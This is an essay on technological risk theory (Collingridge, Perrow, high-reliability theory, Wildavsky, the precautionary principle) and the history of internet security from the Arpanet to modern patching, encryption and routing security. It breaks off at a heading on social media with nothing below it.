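In the 1980s, David Collingridge, Charles Perrow and Aaron Wildavsky each published a book on technological danger that discussed nuclear power at length. Collingridge wanted societies to choose technologies that are cheap to correct, Perrow wanted to abandon a few technologies entirely, and Wildavsky thought people would be safer if they took more small risks.

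### Technologies that are cheap to correct

Collingridge's dilemma, set out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), is that a technology is easiest to change before anyone knows its harms. Croy recounts Collingridge's example of the car in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996). In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution. By 1980 the pollution was obvious, but so much else depended on cars that change was slow and expensive.

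Collingridge doubted that forecasting would ever be good enough, so he tried to make late correction easier. He advised decision-makers to prefer options whose mistakes they could discover quickly and undo cheaply. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling list the warning signs he looked for: long lead times, large units, high capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power stations, system-built tower blocks, large irrigation schemes and the space shuttle.

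He also described how electricity planners can trap themselves. They fear a shortage more than a surplus, so they forecast high demand and build large plants to meet it. Consumers get used to the plentiful supply and use more, which seems to confirm the forecast.

Flexibility usually costs extra, as Collingridge acknowledged. Suppose that a country can build one large power station for $100 million or ten small ones, one after another, for $12 million each. If the plan is sound, the small stations cost $20 million more. If the government realises after two small stations that the plan was a mistake, it has wasted $24 million instead of $100 million, a saving of $76 million. Let p be the chance that the plan is a mistake. The small stations are cheaper on average when:

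76p > 20(1 − p), so p > 20/96 ≈ 0.21

Croy's main objection is that Collingridge gave planners no way to estimate p. If nobody could foresee air pollution in 1908, nobody could have known how much to spend on keeping cars easy to correct. Collingridge held that people can judge how flexible a system is without predicting what will happen to it. Even if so, they still need to know whether the flexibility is worth its cost. Croy therefore proposes a weaker rule, that developers should include some easily corrected options among those they pursue. The objection is sound, although a rough estimate of p may be enough. In the power station example, planners only need to know whether p is above about a fifth.

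People also know more about a new technology's risks early on than Collingridge suggested. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, points out that new technologies often do harm through familiar materials and processes. A new engine still burns fuel, for example, and chemists know what the exhaust contains. The article credits this familiarity for most of the big successes in controlling pollution since the 1970s. However, regulators usually acted only after the pollution had grown. The article accepts that this delay is tolerable only if nature does not collapse suddenly or irreversibly in the meantime.

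Leaded petrol does not fit Collingridge's dilemma well, because Yandell Henderson's warning came while the industry was still small enough to change. The main obstacle to change was the manufacturers' interest in the additive and their control of the research. Collingridge recognised this problem. Genus and Stirling report that he discussed how a few experts can dominate a field and protect an error, using Robert Kehoe's supposedly safe threshold for lead as the example.

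### Complexity and tight coupling

The sociologist Perrow wrote a paper on Three Mile Island for the presidential commission that investigated the accident, then extended his argument to other industries. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he traced certain accidents to two properties of the systems in which they happen.

The first is *interactive complexity*, meaning that parts can affect one another outside the intended sequence, often where operators cannot see it. At Three Mile Island, a little water leaked into the air lines that worked the plant's instruments, and this stopped the pumps that supplied the steam generators. The second is *tight coupling*, which Perrow defines as "no slack or buffer or give between two items" (quoted in *when accidents are normal*, an essay on the book). One failure then leads quickly to the next, leaving little time to intervene.

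Perrow placed industries on a grid according to these properties:

| | Simple, linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, power grids, railways | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, post offices | Universities, research firms, mines |

Perrow expected accidents in systems where engineers cannot foresee every combination of failures and operators have no time to work out what is happening. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the way the system works, although they may be very rare. Universities and dams each meet only one of these conditions. A university is complex, but staff can reschedule a cancelled lecture. Engineers understand how a dam fails, although they have little time to repair it once it starts to fail.

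Perrow also thought that managers of systems that are both complex and tightly coupled face contradictory demands. Their operators need freedom to improvise when complexity produces something unexpected, but tight coupling also requires them to carry out rehearsed instructions at once. He did not believe an organisation could do both.

Where a system belongs on Perrow's grid is a matter of judgement. Perrow treated the electricity network as linear and tightly coupled. But IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2018) notes that one power station can often substitute for another, which loosens the coupling. It also notes that a disturbance in Atlanta can show up in Albany, which suggests complex interactions.

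Perrow argued that safeguards can cause accidents, because every added device is another part that can break or interfere with the rest. At the Fermi reactor near Detroit, the builders added metal plates late in construction as a precaution against a meltdown. In 1966 a piece of one came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted. Safeguards can also change how people behave. Perrow described ships' captains who relied on radar to go faster in fog and then collided. At Chernobyl, the operators put the reactor into a dangerous state to test a safety measure.

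However, a safeguard that causes some accidents may still prevent more. Suppose a plant has a serious accident once in 1,000 years. A new device prevents nine-tenths of these accidents, but its own malfunctions cause another kind once in 2,000 years. The yearly risk falls from 0.001 to 0.0001 + 0.0005 = 0.0006, so the device is worth having. If its malfunctions caused an accident once in 1,000 years, the risk would rise to 0.0011, above the original 0.001. Examples such as Fermi show that a safeguard can increase the risk, but to know whether it does at a given plant, someone has to estimate both the accidents it prevents and the accidents it causes.

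Perrow recommended abandoning nuclear power and nuclear weapons, because their worst accidents were so destructive and he thought there were reasonable alternatives. He would have restricted genetic engineering and some shipping, and kept airliners and chemical plants while making them safer.

MIT Technology Review's *Normal Accidents* (2000) credits Perrow with foresight, since the disasters at Bhopal and Chernobyl, the crash of the space shuttle Challenger and the Exxon Valdez oil spill all came after his book. But Perrow later thought that several of these disasters had more ordinary causes, such as managers who ignored warnings. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins made the same criticism of Perrow's original example, Three Mile Island. Passing on the warning from Davis-Besse would have prevented that accident, without anyone having to foresee a strange combination of failures.

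The theory is also sometimes stated more strongly than the evidence supports. *Normal Accidents* (2019), a summary by AHRQ, the American agency for health care quality, describes Perrow as claiming that a major accident in such systems becomes more likely over time whatever people do about safety. Commercial flying contradicts that claim, since aircraft belong in Perrow's most dangerous category and fatal accidents per flight have fallen by more than 90% since 1970. The economist Jason Collins's view fits the record better. In *Charles Perrow's Normal Accidents*, he accepts that some accidents are unavoidable but thinks that better incentives and competent management could make many of these systems safer.

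### Organisations that rarely fail

In the mid-1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study organisations that had far fewer accidents than their work seemed likely to cause. They observed US Navy aircraft carriers, the FAA's air traffic controllers and a Californian electricity company. Their approach became known as high-reliability theory.

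An aircraft carrier launches and lands jets on a short, moving deck crowded with fuel, weapons and people. Most of the crew are young and leave after about three years. La Porte and his colleagues found that sailors trained constantly, and that several people independently checked each important setting. Even the most junior sailor on deck could stop a landing. In one case, a sailor on the Carl Vinson reported losing a tool on the deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. The crew sent the airborne planes to bases on land until they found the tool. The next day his commanders praised him in a ceremony on the deck.

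La Porte and Paula Consolini reported in 1991 that authority moved as conditions changed. In quiet periods people followed rank and procedure. When the work became intense, they deferred to whoever had the relevant skill, and for certain emergencies they had a rehearsed plan. Similarly, when an air traffic controller became very busy, colleagues gathered round the screen to look for dangers and offer help. These observations bear directly on Perrow's claim about contradictory demands, because an organisation could be centralised at one moment and decentralised at the next.

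Perrow replied that carriers and air traffic control were easier cases than they looked. A jet that cannot land can circle, refuel in the air or fly to another base, and controllers can keep flights on the ground, so the coupling is looser than in a reactor. Both organisations also practise all day and see their mistakes immediately. The researchers had chosen them for their good records, so the studies could not establish whether less reliable organisations had the same habits. Carriers have also had disasters, and the Navy improved its equipment and training after a fire on the USS Forrestal killed 134 people in 1967. Scott Sagan tested both theories against nuclear near misses and found more support for Perrow's.

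La Porte and Rochlin answered that they had never promised freedom from accidents. They had described how some organisations performed well under difficult conditions, and they thought few others could afford to do the same. The two theories are therefore less opposed than they appear in the debate, since both sides accept that high reliability is expensive and depends on frequent practice.

Civilian nuclear power offers little practice with severe accidents, yet *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts it as a success. The article credits several layers of protection, the small number of plants and the competence of their operators. In support, it compares the estimated 13,200 deaths caused by pollution from American coal plants in 2010 with the roughly 4,000 that the Chernobyl accident may eventually cause. On these figures, the United States could have replaced its coal plants with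 Chernobyl-type reactors, suffered three such disasters a year and still had fewer deaths.

The arithmetic is right, but it counts only deaths. Soviet and later authorities moved roughly 350,000 people off contaminated land around Chernobyl, so three such disasters a year would displace about a million people. The article also attributes only about 50 deaths to the Fukushima evacuation, far below the official figure of roughly 2,300. The comparison is a good argument against coal, but it does not refute Perrow, who worried about rare events that overwhelm a society's ability to cope.

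### Wildavsky's defence of trial and error

Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist who also worked at Berkeley, responded quite differently to Three Mile Island. In a letter dated four days after the accident began, Wildavsky (1979) wrote in *Trial Without Error* that he did not think it had disproved his thesis that taking no risk is the highest risk of all. People had become more afraid of almost everything at once, and he doubted that the actual dangers could have grown so fast in so many areas.

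In *Searching for Safety* (1988), Wildavsky defined anticipation as "a mode of control by a central mind" that tries to prevent dangers before they do damage (quoted in *Carrying the Fire*, an essay on the book). He objected that planners can prepare only for dangers they have imagined, and that money spent on a predicted danger that never arrives is unavailable for one that nobody predicted. Small trials, he argued, reveal unexpected harms while the harms are still small, and reveal unexpected benefits too. He therefore opposed the policy he called trial without error, under which nobody may try anything until they can guarantee that it will do no harm.

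One of Wildavsky's models was the human body, which can fight infections it has never encountered. Vaccination instead prepares the body for a particular infection, and he did not object to that kind of anticipation. He thought it worked when people could predict the danger accurately and already knew an effective response. Otherwise, he preferred resources that people could use against many dangers, such as money, knowledge and the ability to organise quickly.

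Wealth matters most in this argument. *Risks in the Modern World*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American group that campaigns against regulation, summarises it as "wealthier is healthier". Richer people can afford better food, safer neighbourhoods and more medical care, so a rule that makes people poorer may also kill some of them. Wildavsky wanted every safety rule to save more people than it killed in this way.

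In 1999 the economists Randall Lutter, John Morrall and Kip Viscusi estimated that each $15 million in regulatory costs led to about one extra death. By that estimate, a rule that costs $1 billion a year and saves 20 lives would cause about 67 deaths, so it would fail Wildavsky's test. The estimate is uncertain because poor health also makes people poor, and because some of the money a rule costs becomes other people's income. Safety rules are also not always a net cost. The American vehicle standards easily passed the test by the government's own estimates, and removing lead from petrol probably made people richer by protecting children's intelligence.

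Wildavsky agreed with Perrow that safeguards can do harm. He and Elizabeth Nichols argued that some of the safety devices regulators had required at nuclear plants made the plants harder to run and inspect, and possibly more dangerous. But Perrow concluded that societies should do without nuclear plants, while Wildavsky wanted regulators to consider the harm a device might do before requiring it.

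Wildavsky accepted that trial and error works only if society can survive the errors, a limit he and Weiner had set a decade earlier. But he feared that opponents of a technology would apply this limit to everything. If regulators assume that no dose of a chemical is safe, they can treat even the smallest trial as a potential disaster and forbid it.

Defenders of trial and error still need a way to tell in advance whether an error will be small. The physicists who calculated whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere could not find out by trial. Trial and error therefore requires a forecast of the worst case, even if no other prediction is reliable. Croy found much the same gap in Collingridge's remedy. Such a forecast is often easier to make than a full account of a technology's effects, but it can still be wrong, as the planners of the Castle Bravo nuclear test discovered.

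Even if society survives a trial, it also matters whether the people exposed to harm agreed to take part. The trial of leaded petrol lasted most of a century, and society survived it, but the people who inhaled the lead had not agreed to it. Resilience helped them very little because they did not know they had been harmed.

### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle grew out of German environmental policy in the 1970s and later became part of European Union law. *Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle* (Garnett and Parsons, 2017) cites another scholar's count of 19 versions of the principle, and distinguishes weaker and stronger ways of applying it.

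The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, contains a weak version of the precautionary principle. Under this version, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Hardly anyone objects, because it only rules out a bad excuse for doing nothing. Under it, the Surgeon General's committee on leaded petrol would have needed a reason other than scientific uncertainty to let sales continue.

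The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and activists wrote in 1998, is much stronger. It covers any threat of harm to health or the environment, however small, and places the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity. On a strict reading, the authorities must forbid the activity until its supporters show it is safe.

The strong version of the precautionary principle requires proof that an option is harmless before anyone chooses it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that this rule forbids every option, including inaction. Banning nuclear power may mean burning more coal, and patients may die waiting for a delayed drug. In Sunstein's view, the principle seems to favor one option only because people notice some dangers and overlook others.

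The strong precautionary principle can forbid every available option. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner's 2013 review for the European Environment Agency, gives the example of bacon. Manufacturers cure meat with nitrites to prevent botulism, a rare but often fatal form of food poisoning, but in the 1970s scientists found that nitrites can form chemicals that cause cancer. A strict rule would have forbidden cured meat with nitrites because of the cancer and without them because of the botulism. In 1978 American regulators instead required less nitrite, together with vitamin C or a similar compound that stops the dangerous chemicals from forming. The meat eventually contained about a fifth as much nitrite as before and was just as well protected against botulism. The regulators found a third option, but the strong principle does not help anyone decide what to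 do when none exists.

European law has mostly avoided the extreme version of the precautionary principle. Guidance from the European Commission in 2000 called for proportionate measures, some attention to costs and benefits, and a review when new evidence appears. Garnett and Parsons examined 15 European laws and judgments and found that lawmakers followed this guidance inconsistently. Judges were more consistent and generally required plausible evidence of a hazard before accepting a precautionary measure.

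Sunstein accepted a limited form of precaution. For possible catastrophes to which nobody can assign a probability, he proposed that governments choose the option with the least bad worst case. To apply this rule, governments must know the worst case of each option, including doing without the technology.

### How often are alarms false?

Critics of precaution say it leads governments to regulate imaginary dangers. When the European Environment Agency prepared its first collection of ignored warnings, published in 2001, it asked industry representatives for examples of unnecessary precaution and received none that it considered suitable. Hansen and Tickner therefore searched the literature and interviewed experts. They collected 88 alleged false alarms and judged only four of the allegations correct.

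They counted a case only if a government had acted against a suspected risk and later research had shown, with "high confidence", that the risk did not exist. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real dangers, and the evidence on another third was still uncertain. In most of the others, no government had acted, the critics had looked at only one of several dangers, or regulators had been trading one risk against another.

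One of the four real false alarms began in January 1976, when a new strain of swine flu infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one of them. The virus resembled the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, and President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole American population. About 40 million people received the vaccine, but the epidemic never came. By mid-December, officials had reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths. The disease was more common among vaccinated people, and the government stopped the programme. Hansen and Tickner nevertheless think the decision to vaccinate may have been reasonable given the evidence at the time.

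The other three were a label warning that the sweetener saccharin might cause cancer, long delays in approving the irradiation of food to kill germs, and a decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned. Only the saccharin and irradiation cases involved restricting a technology. In the swine flu case, the government's precaution was to use a technology on a very large scale.

The figure of 4 in 88 shows how often examples chosen by critics of regulation met the review's definition of a false alarm. It does not measure how often precautionary rules are mistaken, because the 88 cases are not a fair sample of such rules. Most came from a handful of publications, including a later book by Wildavsky, and the critics presumably picked examples that suited their arguments.

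That definition also affects the result, because an alarm with an uncertain outcome does not count as false. Without the uncertain cases, those where no government acted, and those where the dispute was about something else, about 29 real dangers and the four false alarms remain. Roughly one alarm in eight was then false, instead of one in 22. Some of the classifications are also debatable. Hansen and Tickner count acid rain as a real danger because it damaged some sensitive mountain forests, although the critics had mainly denied that it threatened forests in general. They do not count the long pause in building American reactors as regulation, because no law required it, but they count the slow approval of food irradiation as a regulatory mistake.

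Some false alarms may be impossible to find. If a government bans a product early, nobody uses it, and researchers may never collect the evidence that it was safe. An invention that a company abandons because of the cost of approval is even less likely to appear in a list of 88 controversies.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced, which is more than their evidence can support. The agency's collections of ignored warnings have the opposite bias, because its editors looked for warnings that had proved correct. A better study would list all the warnings scientists gave in a particular year, before anyone knew which were right, and follow each for several decades.

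## Internet security since 1969

Software ought to be easy to correct by Collingridge's standard, because a programmer can rewrite a faulty program and send the new version anywhere almost for free. The internet is harder to correct because it links machines that belong to millions of owners, and nobody can switch it off for repairs. Engineers who want to make it safer have to get those owners to install something new while everything old keeps running.

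### A network designed to survive

The US Defense Department's research agency, now called DARPA, started the Arpanet, the internet's forerunner, in 1969. In the 1970s it funded protocols, the common rules that let separate networks exchange data. Clark (1988), one of the protocols' chief architects, listed their seven goals in order of importance in *The Design Philosophy of the DARPA Internet Protocols*. The first was to keep communication going when parts of the network failed, and the last was to let operators account for the resources people used.

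This order reflected the network's military purpose. Clark wrote that in a war, people care less about keeping detailed accounts than about getting whatever equipment they have into use. He thought the designers of a commercial network would have put accountability near the top and survival near the bottom.

Clark used "accountability" mainly to mean measuring traffic, not catching criminals, but the design made both difficult. The machines that passed data between networks kept no record of the conversations they carried. If one failed, the computers at each end still had a record of what they had sent and could continue by another route. The drawback was that the network could not check what those computers were doing and had to rely on them to behave properly.

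In comments he added in 2013, Clark noted that his 1988 paper never used the word "security", which he found odd. He had discussed failures without suggesting that someone might cause them deliberately. He also described how the network could hide programmers' mistakes. It recovered from them so well that the only symptom was poor performance, and the design included no one to whom a machine could report the problem.

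The designers did some early work on security. Vint Cerf, who co-designed the protocols, worked on an encrypted version with the National Security Agency in the 1970s, but the technology was classified, so he could not share it with the universities on the network. Few people missed encryption while the users were mostly researchers who knew one another. But the network grew from about 200 computers to more than 60,000 in the seven years to early 1989, according to *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a study by GAO, Congress's auditors.

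### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm onto the internet. It got into computers through two flaws in widely used software and by guessing weak passwords. Morris apparently did not intend any damage, but the worm kept reinfecting the same machines until they were too overloaded to run anything else.

The Morris worm reportedly infected up to 6,000 computers, but this often-repeated figure is uncertain. Paul Graham, a programmer and friend of Morris, later recalled that it came from someone's guess that the internet had about 60,000 computers and that the worm might have infected a tenth of them.

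University experts removed the worm from most sites within two days. GAO found that it had done no permanent damage but warned that, with a few changes, it could have done a great deal. GAO also found that no organisation was responsible for the internet as a whole, which had made it hard to circulate warnings and fixes. In later break-ins, intruders used a known software flaw. One site's supplier had not provided a fix, and another site had received the fix but not installed it.

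DARPA set up the first Computer Emergency Response Team, or CERT, at Carnegie Mellon University less than two weeks after the worm. William Scherlis, who had helped with DARPA's response and recommended a permanent team, calls the worm the moment "when scale overtook trust" in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM. DARPA (1988) intended CERT to be a prototype, and other organisations soon formed their own teams. The teams had trouble working together across languages and time zones, according to FIRST, the association that response teams founded in 1990 to coordinate their work.

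A jury convicted Morris that year under a 1986 computer crime law, and the judge gave him probation, a fine and community service. The internet now had people whose job was to respond to attacks and a precedent for punishing attackers, but still no way to get a fix onto somebody else's machine.

### Slammer and the undelivered patch

In July 2002 David Litchfield, a British security researcher, found a buffer overflow in Microsoft's database software. An attacker could send the program more data than it had set aside space for, and the excess would overwrite other parts of the computer's memory with the attacker's instructions. A report for the US Air Force had already described this danger in 1972, and the Morris worm had exploited a similar mistake. Microsoft released a patch before the flaw became public.

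Six months later, on 25 January 2003, somebody released Slammer, a worm that used it. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) found that it infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, and at least 75,000 machines in total. The worm had no instructions to damage anything, but its traffic overloaded networks. Airlines cancelled flights, cash machines stopped working, and emergency dispatchers near Seattle lost their data-entry terminals.

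Slammer was fast because it was tiny. Earlier worms had to contact a computer, wait for a reply and then send their code. Slammer's 376 bytes fitted into a single packet, so an infected machine could fire copies at random addresses without waiting. In the early minutes each one tried about 4,000 addresses a second. The internet then had 2^32 possible addresses, about 4.3 billion, so if V of them belonged to vulnerable machines, each copy of the worm found new victims at this rate per second:

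4,000 × V / 2^32

With 75,000 vulnerable machines the rate is 0.07, or one victim every 14 seconds, and the number of infected machines doubles about every ten seconds. The same formula shows what better patching would have done, starting from one infected machine:

| Unpatched machines | Doubling time at first | Time to infect 90% of them |
|---|---|---|
| 75,000 | 10 seconds | 3 minutes |
| 37,500 | 20 seconds | 6 minutes |
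| 7,500 | 99 seconds | 27 minutes |

The real worm took somewhat longer than three minutes because it overloaded the networks it was using. In the last row, nine-tenths of the owners have installed the patch, which protects their machines, but the worm still infects most of the others within half an hour. Many network managers blocked Slammer's traffic within an hour, even though it was a Saturday, but Moore and colleagues concluded that this did nothing to limit the spread. An hour's delay would have mattered much less with Code Red, a 2001 worm that doubled in number every 37 minutes.

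Carelessness was only part of the reason so many people had not installed the six-month-old patch. Installing it meant replacing files by hand, and administrators feared that a change might break a database their company depended on. Some people did not know they had the database program, because it was included in other products. Even Microsoft had unpatched machines, and Slammer disrupted its internal network.

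### Making repair the default

Microsoft had already begun to change its practice. In a January 2002 memo, Bill Gates told employees to choose security when it conflicted with new features. The company then stopped most work on Windows for about two months while thousands of programmers looked for flaws. But it could not rewrite all the software its customers were already running, and Slammer spread a year after the memo.

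In late 2003 Microsoft began releasing most patches on a fixed day each month so that administrators could plan for them. In 2004 a major update to Windows XP turned on a firewall, which blocks unwanted connections, and pressed users to accept patches automatically. From 2008 Google's Chrome browser updated itself without asking. Thomas Duebendorfer of Google and Stefan Frei found in 2009 that 97% of Chrome users had the latest version within three weeks of its release. The figure was 85% for Firefox, whose users had to agree to the update, and 53% for Apple's Safari.

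Users need to install patches quickly, partly because a patch also helps attackers. Attackers can compare the old program with the new one to find the flaw, then attack anyone who has not updated. The Blaster worm appeared in August 2003, less than four weeks after Microsoft's patch. The WannaCry worm hit more than 200,000 computers in May 2017, two months after Microsoft had patched the flaw it used, and British hospitals cancelled thousands of appointments. The US National Security Agency had found that flaw first and kept it secret for its own use, until someone stole and published the tool that exploited it.

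Automatic updating also spreads a supplier's mistakes to every customer immediately. In June 2017 Russian military hackers hid destructive software in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program, and the resulting NotPetya attack caused roughly $10 billion in damage worldwide. In July 2024 the security firm CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Even so, internet users would almost certainly be worse off if they had to install updates by hand.

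Companies also got better at finding flaws before attackers did. In the 1990s, they often sent legal threats to researchers who reported flaws. Under a bug bounty program, a company instead pays researchers for these reports. Netscape offered the first well-known bounty in 1995, and Google paid about $12 million in bounties in 2024. Brokers who sell flaws to governments often pay more, so bounties work partly because many researchers prefer to have the flaw fixed.

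Automated testing grew out of a chance observation in 1988, when Barton Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, noticed that electrical noise on his phone line was crashing programs. He had students feed random characters to standard tools, and about a quarter to a third of the tools crashed or froze. This method, called fuzzing, now runs continuously on large numbers of computers. Google started a free fuzzing service for widely used open-source programs after the 2014 discovery of Heartbleed, a flaw in encryption software that a large share of websites relied on and that a handful of poorly funded volunteers maintained. By 2025 the service had found more than 13,000 security flaws.

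Some companies go further and prevent buffer overflows by using programming languages such as Rust, which make it very hard for a program to write past the end of a piece of memory. Google reported that memory errors fell from 76% of the security flaws in its Android system in 2019 to 24% in 2024, mainly because programmers wrote new code in safer languages. They left most of the old code alone, and its worst flaws were gradually found. These safer languages reached ordinary products about 50 years after the Air Force report.

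### Why encryption spread and secure routing lagged

In the 1990s almost all web traffic travelled as plain text, which anyone along the route could read or change. Netscape introduced encrypted connections in the middle of the decade, but for years mainly banks and shops used them. According to Google, 30% to 45% of page visits in Chrome used encrypted connections in 2015, depending on the type of device. By about 2020 the share had reached 95% to 99%, where it has stayed.

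Encryption had remained uncommon on the web partly because website owners had to buy a certificate, a signed file that proves the site's identity, and install it by hand every year or two. In 2013, Edward Snowden's revelations about mass surveillance gave companies a reason to adopt encryption. In 2015, Let's Encrypt, a non-profit group funded by donors including Mozilla and Google, began issuing certificates free and automatically. Google ranked encrypted sites slightly higher in search results, and from 2018 Chrome labelled all other sites "not secure".

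Internet routing had an equally old weakness. The internet consists of tens of thousands of independent networks, and each announces to its neighbours which addresses it can reach. Networks originally accepted these announcements without checking them and passed them on. In February 2008 Pakistan's government ordered local providers to block YouTube. Pakistan Telecom did so by announcing a false route to YouTube's addresses. The announcement spread to networks abroad, and much of the world lost access to YouTube for about two hours. Thieves have since used the same weakness to divert traffic and steal cryptocurrency.

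In the main repair, the holder of a set of addresses publishes a signed record of which network may announce those addresses, and other networks reject announcements that contradict the record. Engineers standardised the system around 2012. In May 2024, signed records covered just over half of the internet's routes, according to a monitor run by the US standards agency NIST. Rejecting false announcements was far less common, and measurements by the Asia-Pacific address registry suggested that the networks doing so served roughly a quarter of users.

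The difference is mostly in who does the work and who benefits. A website that adopts encryption protects its own visitors immediately, whatever other websites do, and after 2015 it could do so for almost no money. A network that publishes records is protected only if other networks check them. Checking takes work and carries some risk of cutting off a customer by mistake, and it largely protects other people's traffic. A few browser makers could also press every website to adopt encryption, while no company has similar power over every network.

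Signed records leave a further gap, because a network can still lie about the path to an address while naming the correct destination. A stronger protocol, standardised in 2017, has each network along the path sign the announcement. Suppose a typical path crosses four networks and each adopts the protocol independently of the others. The chance that the whole path is protected is then the adoption rate to the fourth power:

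| Share that has adopted | Websites protected by encryption | Paths protected by signing |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 6% |
| 80% | 80% | 41% |
| 95% | 95% | 81% |

The first networks to pay for the stronger protocol would gain almost nothing, and hardly any have adopted it. Simple checking of records has done better because a few very large carriers, which pass traffic between many smaller networks, began rejecting false routes around 2020 and so protected their customers. Steamboat owners and petrol companies faced a similar incentive until governments changed it with rules that applied to everyone. In 2024, more than 15 years after the YouTube incident, the US communications regulator proposed requiring the largest broadband providers to file plans for securing their routes.

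### The controls on encryption

Web encryption might have spread much later if the US government had kept its policy of the early 1990s, when American law classed strong encryption as a munition and required a licence to export it. Officials feared that encryption would help criminals and terrorists hide from the police, and foreign governments hide from American spies. This was anticipatory control, since officials restricted the spread of private encryption before it had done much harm.

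In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, wrote a free encryption program called PGP, which soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case without charging him. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls but leave copies of the keys with two government agencies. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed how users could defeat that feature, and few people bought the chip anyway.

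The export rules did more practical damage. Companies could generally export only encryption with 40-bit keys, so Netscape made a version of its browser with weaker encryption for users outside the United States. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, used about 120 computers to try the possible keys for one message and found the right one in eight days. The American version used 128-bit keys, and trying all of those would have taken about 3 × 10^26 times as long as trying all the 40-bit keys.

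Opponents of the export controls printed encryption code on T-shirts to show how hard it was to treat mathematics as a weapon. They had stronger support from a National Research Council committee, which concluded in 1996 that the benefits of widespread encryption outweighed the harm to police and intelligence work. In 1999 Lance Hoffman and colleagues counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. Foreign criminals could therefore get strong encryption despite the controls, while American companies lost sales and their foreign customers got poor protection because of them. After an appeals court ruled in 1999 that the restrictions on one mathematician's code violated his freedom of speech, the government dropped most of the controls in January 2000.

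Many websites kept supporting the old, weak export-grade encryption for compatibility after the rules ended. In 2015 researchers found that an attacker could trick modern browsers into using it, and that roughly a third of encrypted sites were vulnerable.

In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan use this history to argue against extraordinary restrictions on new technologies, since encryption became the basis of online shopping and banking. The officials were partly right, because encryption does hinder some investigations and ransomware gangs use it to lock victims' files. But the officials gave little weight to what it protected. In December 2024, after Chinese hackers broke into American phone companies and some of the systems used for police wiretaps, a senior official at the US cybersecurity agency advised people to use encrypted messaging.

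Restriction might work better on a technology that is rarer and mainly useful to attackers than it did on encryption. Encryption was mainly a defensive tool, other countries already had it, and anyone could copy it.

### What the losses measure

People reported losing $20.9 billion to internet crime in 2025, 26% more than the year before, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). The bureau received just over a million complaints. In 2001, soon after its complaint centre opened, it received about 50,000, with reported losses of $17.8 million. The news site CyberScoop (2026) says the figures show "a worsening digital crime environment" and notes that losses have risen almost fivefold since 2020.

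These figures include only reported losses, so the true total could be far larger. The Federal Trade Commission estimated that Americans lost between $23.7 billion and $158.3 billion to fraud of all kinds in 2023, depending on how much it assumed went unreported. Reported losses could also change because victims became more or less willing to report, even if crime stayed the same. The FBI figures also leave out much of what an attack costs. Victims reported only $32 million in ransomware losses for 2025, a number the FBI calls "artificially low" because it normally excludes lost business and repairs, and because some victims give no figure. A single ransomware attack on the American payments firm Change Healthcare in 2024 cost its owner about $3 billion.

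People also do far more online than they used to. American online retail sales grew about three and a half times between 2015 and 2024, from roughly $340 billion to $1.2 trillion. ASIS International's *Half of 2025 U.S. Fraud Losses Were Linked to Cryptocurrency Scams* cites 288,000 complaints in 2015, and the number grew by a similar factor, to a million in 2025. But reported losses rose much faster than sales, from about $1 billion in 2015 to $16.6 billion in 2024. Growth in use can therefore account for most of the increase in complaints but only a small part of the increase in losses. Retail sales are a crude measure of use here, since most of the money is now lost on things other than shopping.

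The kind of crime has changed as well. Fraud accounted for almost 85% of the losses in 2025, including $7.2 billion from fake cryptocurrency investments. In a typical case, a stranger befriends the victim online, shows them imaginary profits and persuades them to send more money. The five categories that the FBI groups as cyber threats (data breaches, ransomware, malicious software, hijacked phone numbers and networks of captured computers) made up about 2.5% of the losses. Even if their true share were several times larger, most of the reported losses would still come from deceiving people, a problem that software patches cannot fix.

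Some evidence suggests that machines have become harder to break into. In 2015 a broker called Zerodium offered $1 million for a way to take over an iPhone remotely. By 2024 a rival, Crowdfense, was offering $5 million to $7 million for a comparable attack. Demand from governments may explain part of the increase, but prices probably would not have risen so much if attacks had become easy to find. Cheap devices have not improved in the same way. The FBI warned in 2025 that criminals were taking over home routers whose makers no longer issued patches.

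Kapoor and Narayanan call the record a success, though they concede that teenagers brought down some of the largest websites and that government action could plausibly have reduced the harm. They judge the record by whether people could keep using an open network and defend it, and by that measure they are right. In 2023 Jen Easterly, then head of the US cybersecurity agency, used a different measure. She argued that people had come to accept dangerously flawed software as normal, and that its makers should bear the burden instead of their customers.

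Survival is a weak answer to Easterly's complaint, because an industry can survive for decades while its customers bear the harm from its mistakes, as American car buyers did until the 1960s. Software companies have usually avoided liability through their licence terms, although this is starting to change. A European Union law passed in 2024 will require makers of most connected products to supply security updates, with the main duties due to apply from December 2027. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most people tricked into sending a payment, up to £85,000 each. The sending and receiving banks split the refund equally, so both have a reason to stop the payment.

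## Social media since the 1990s

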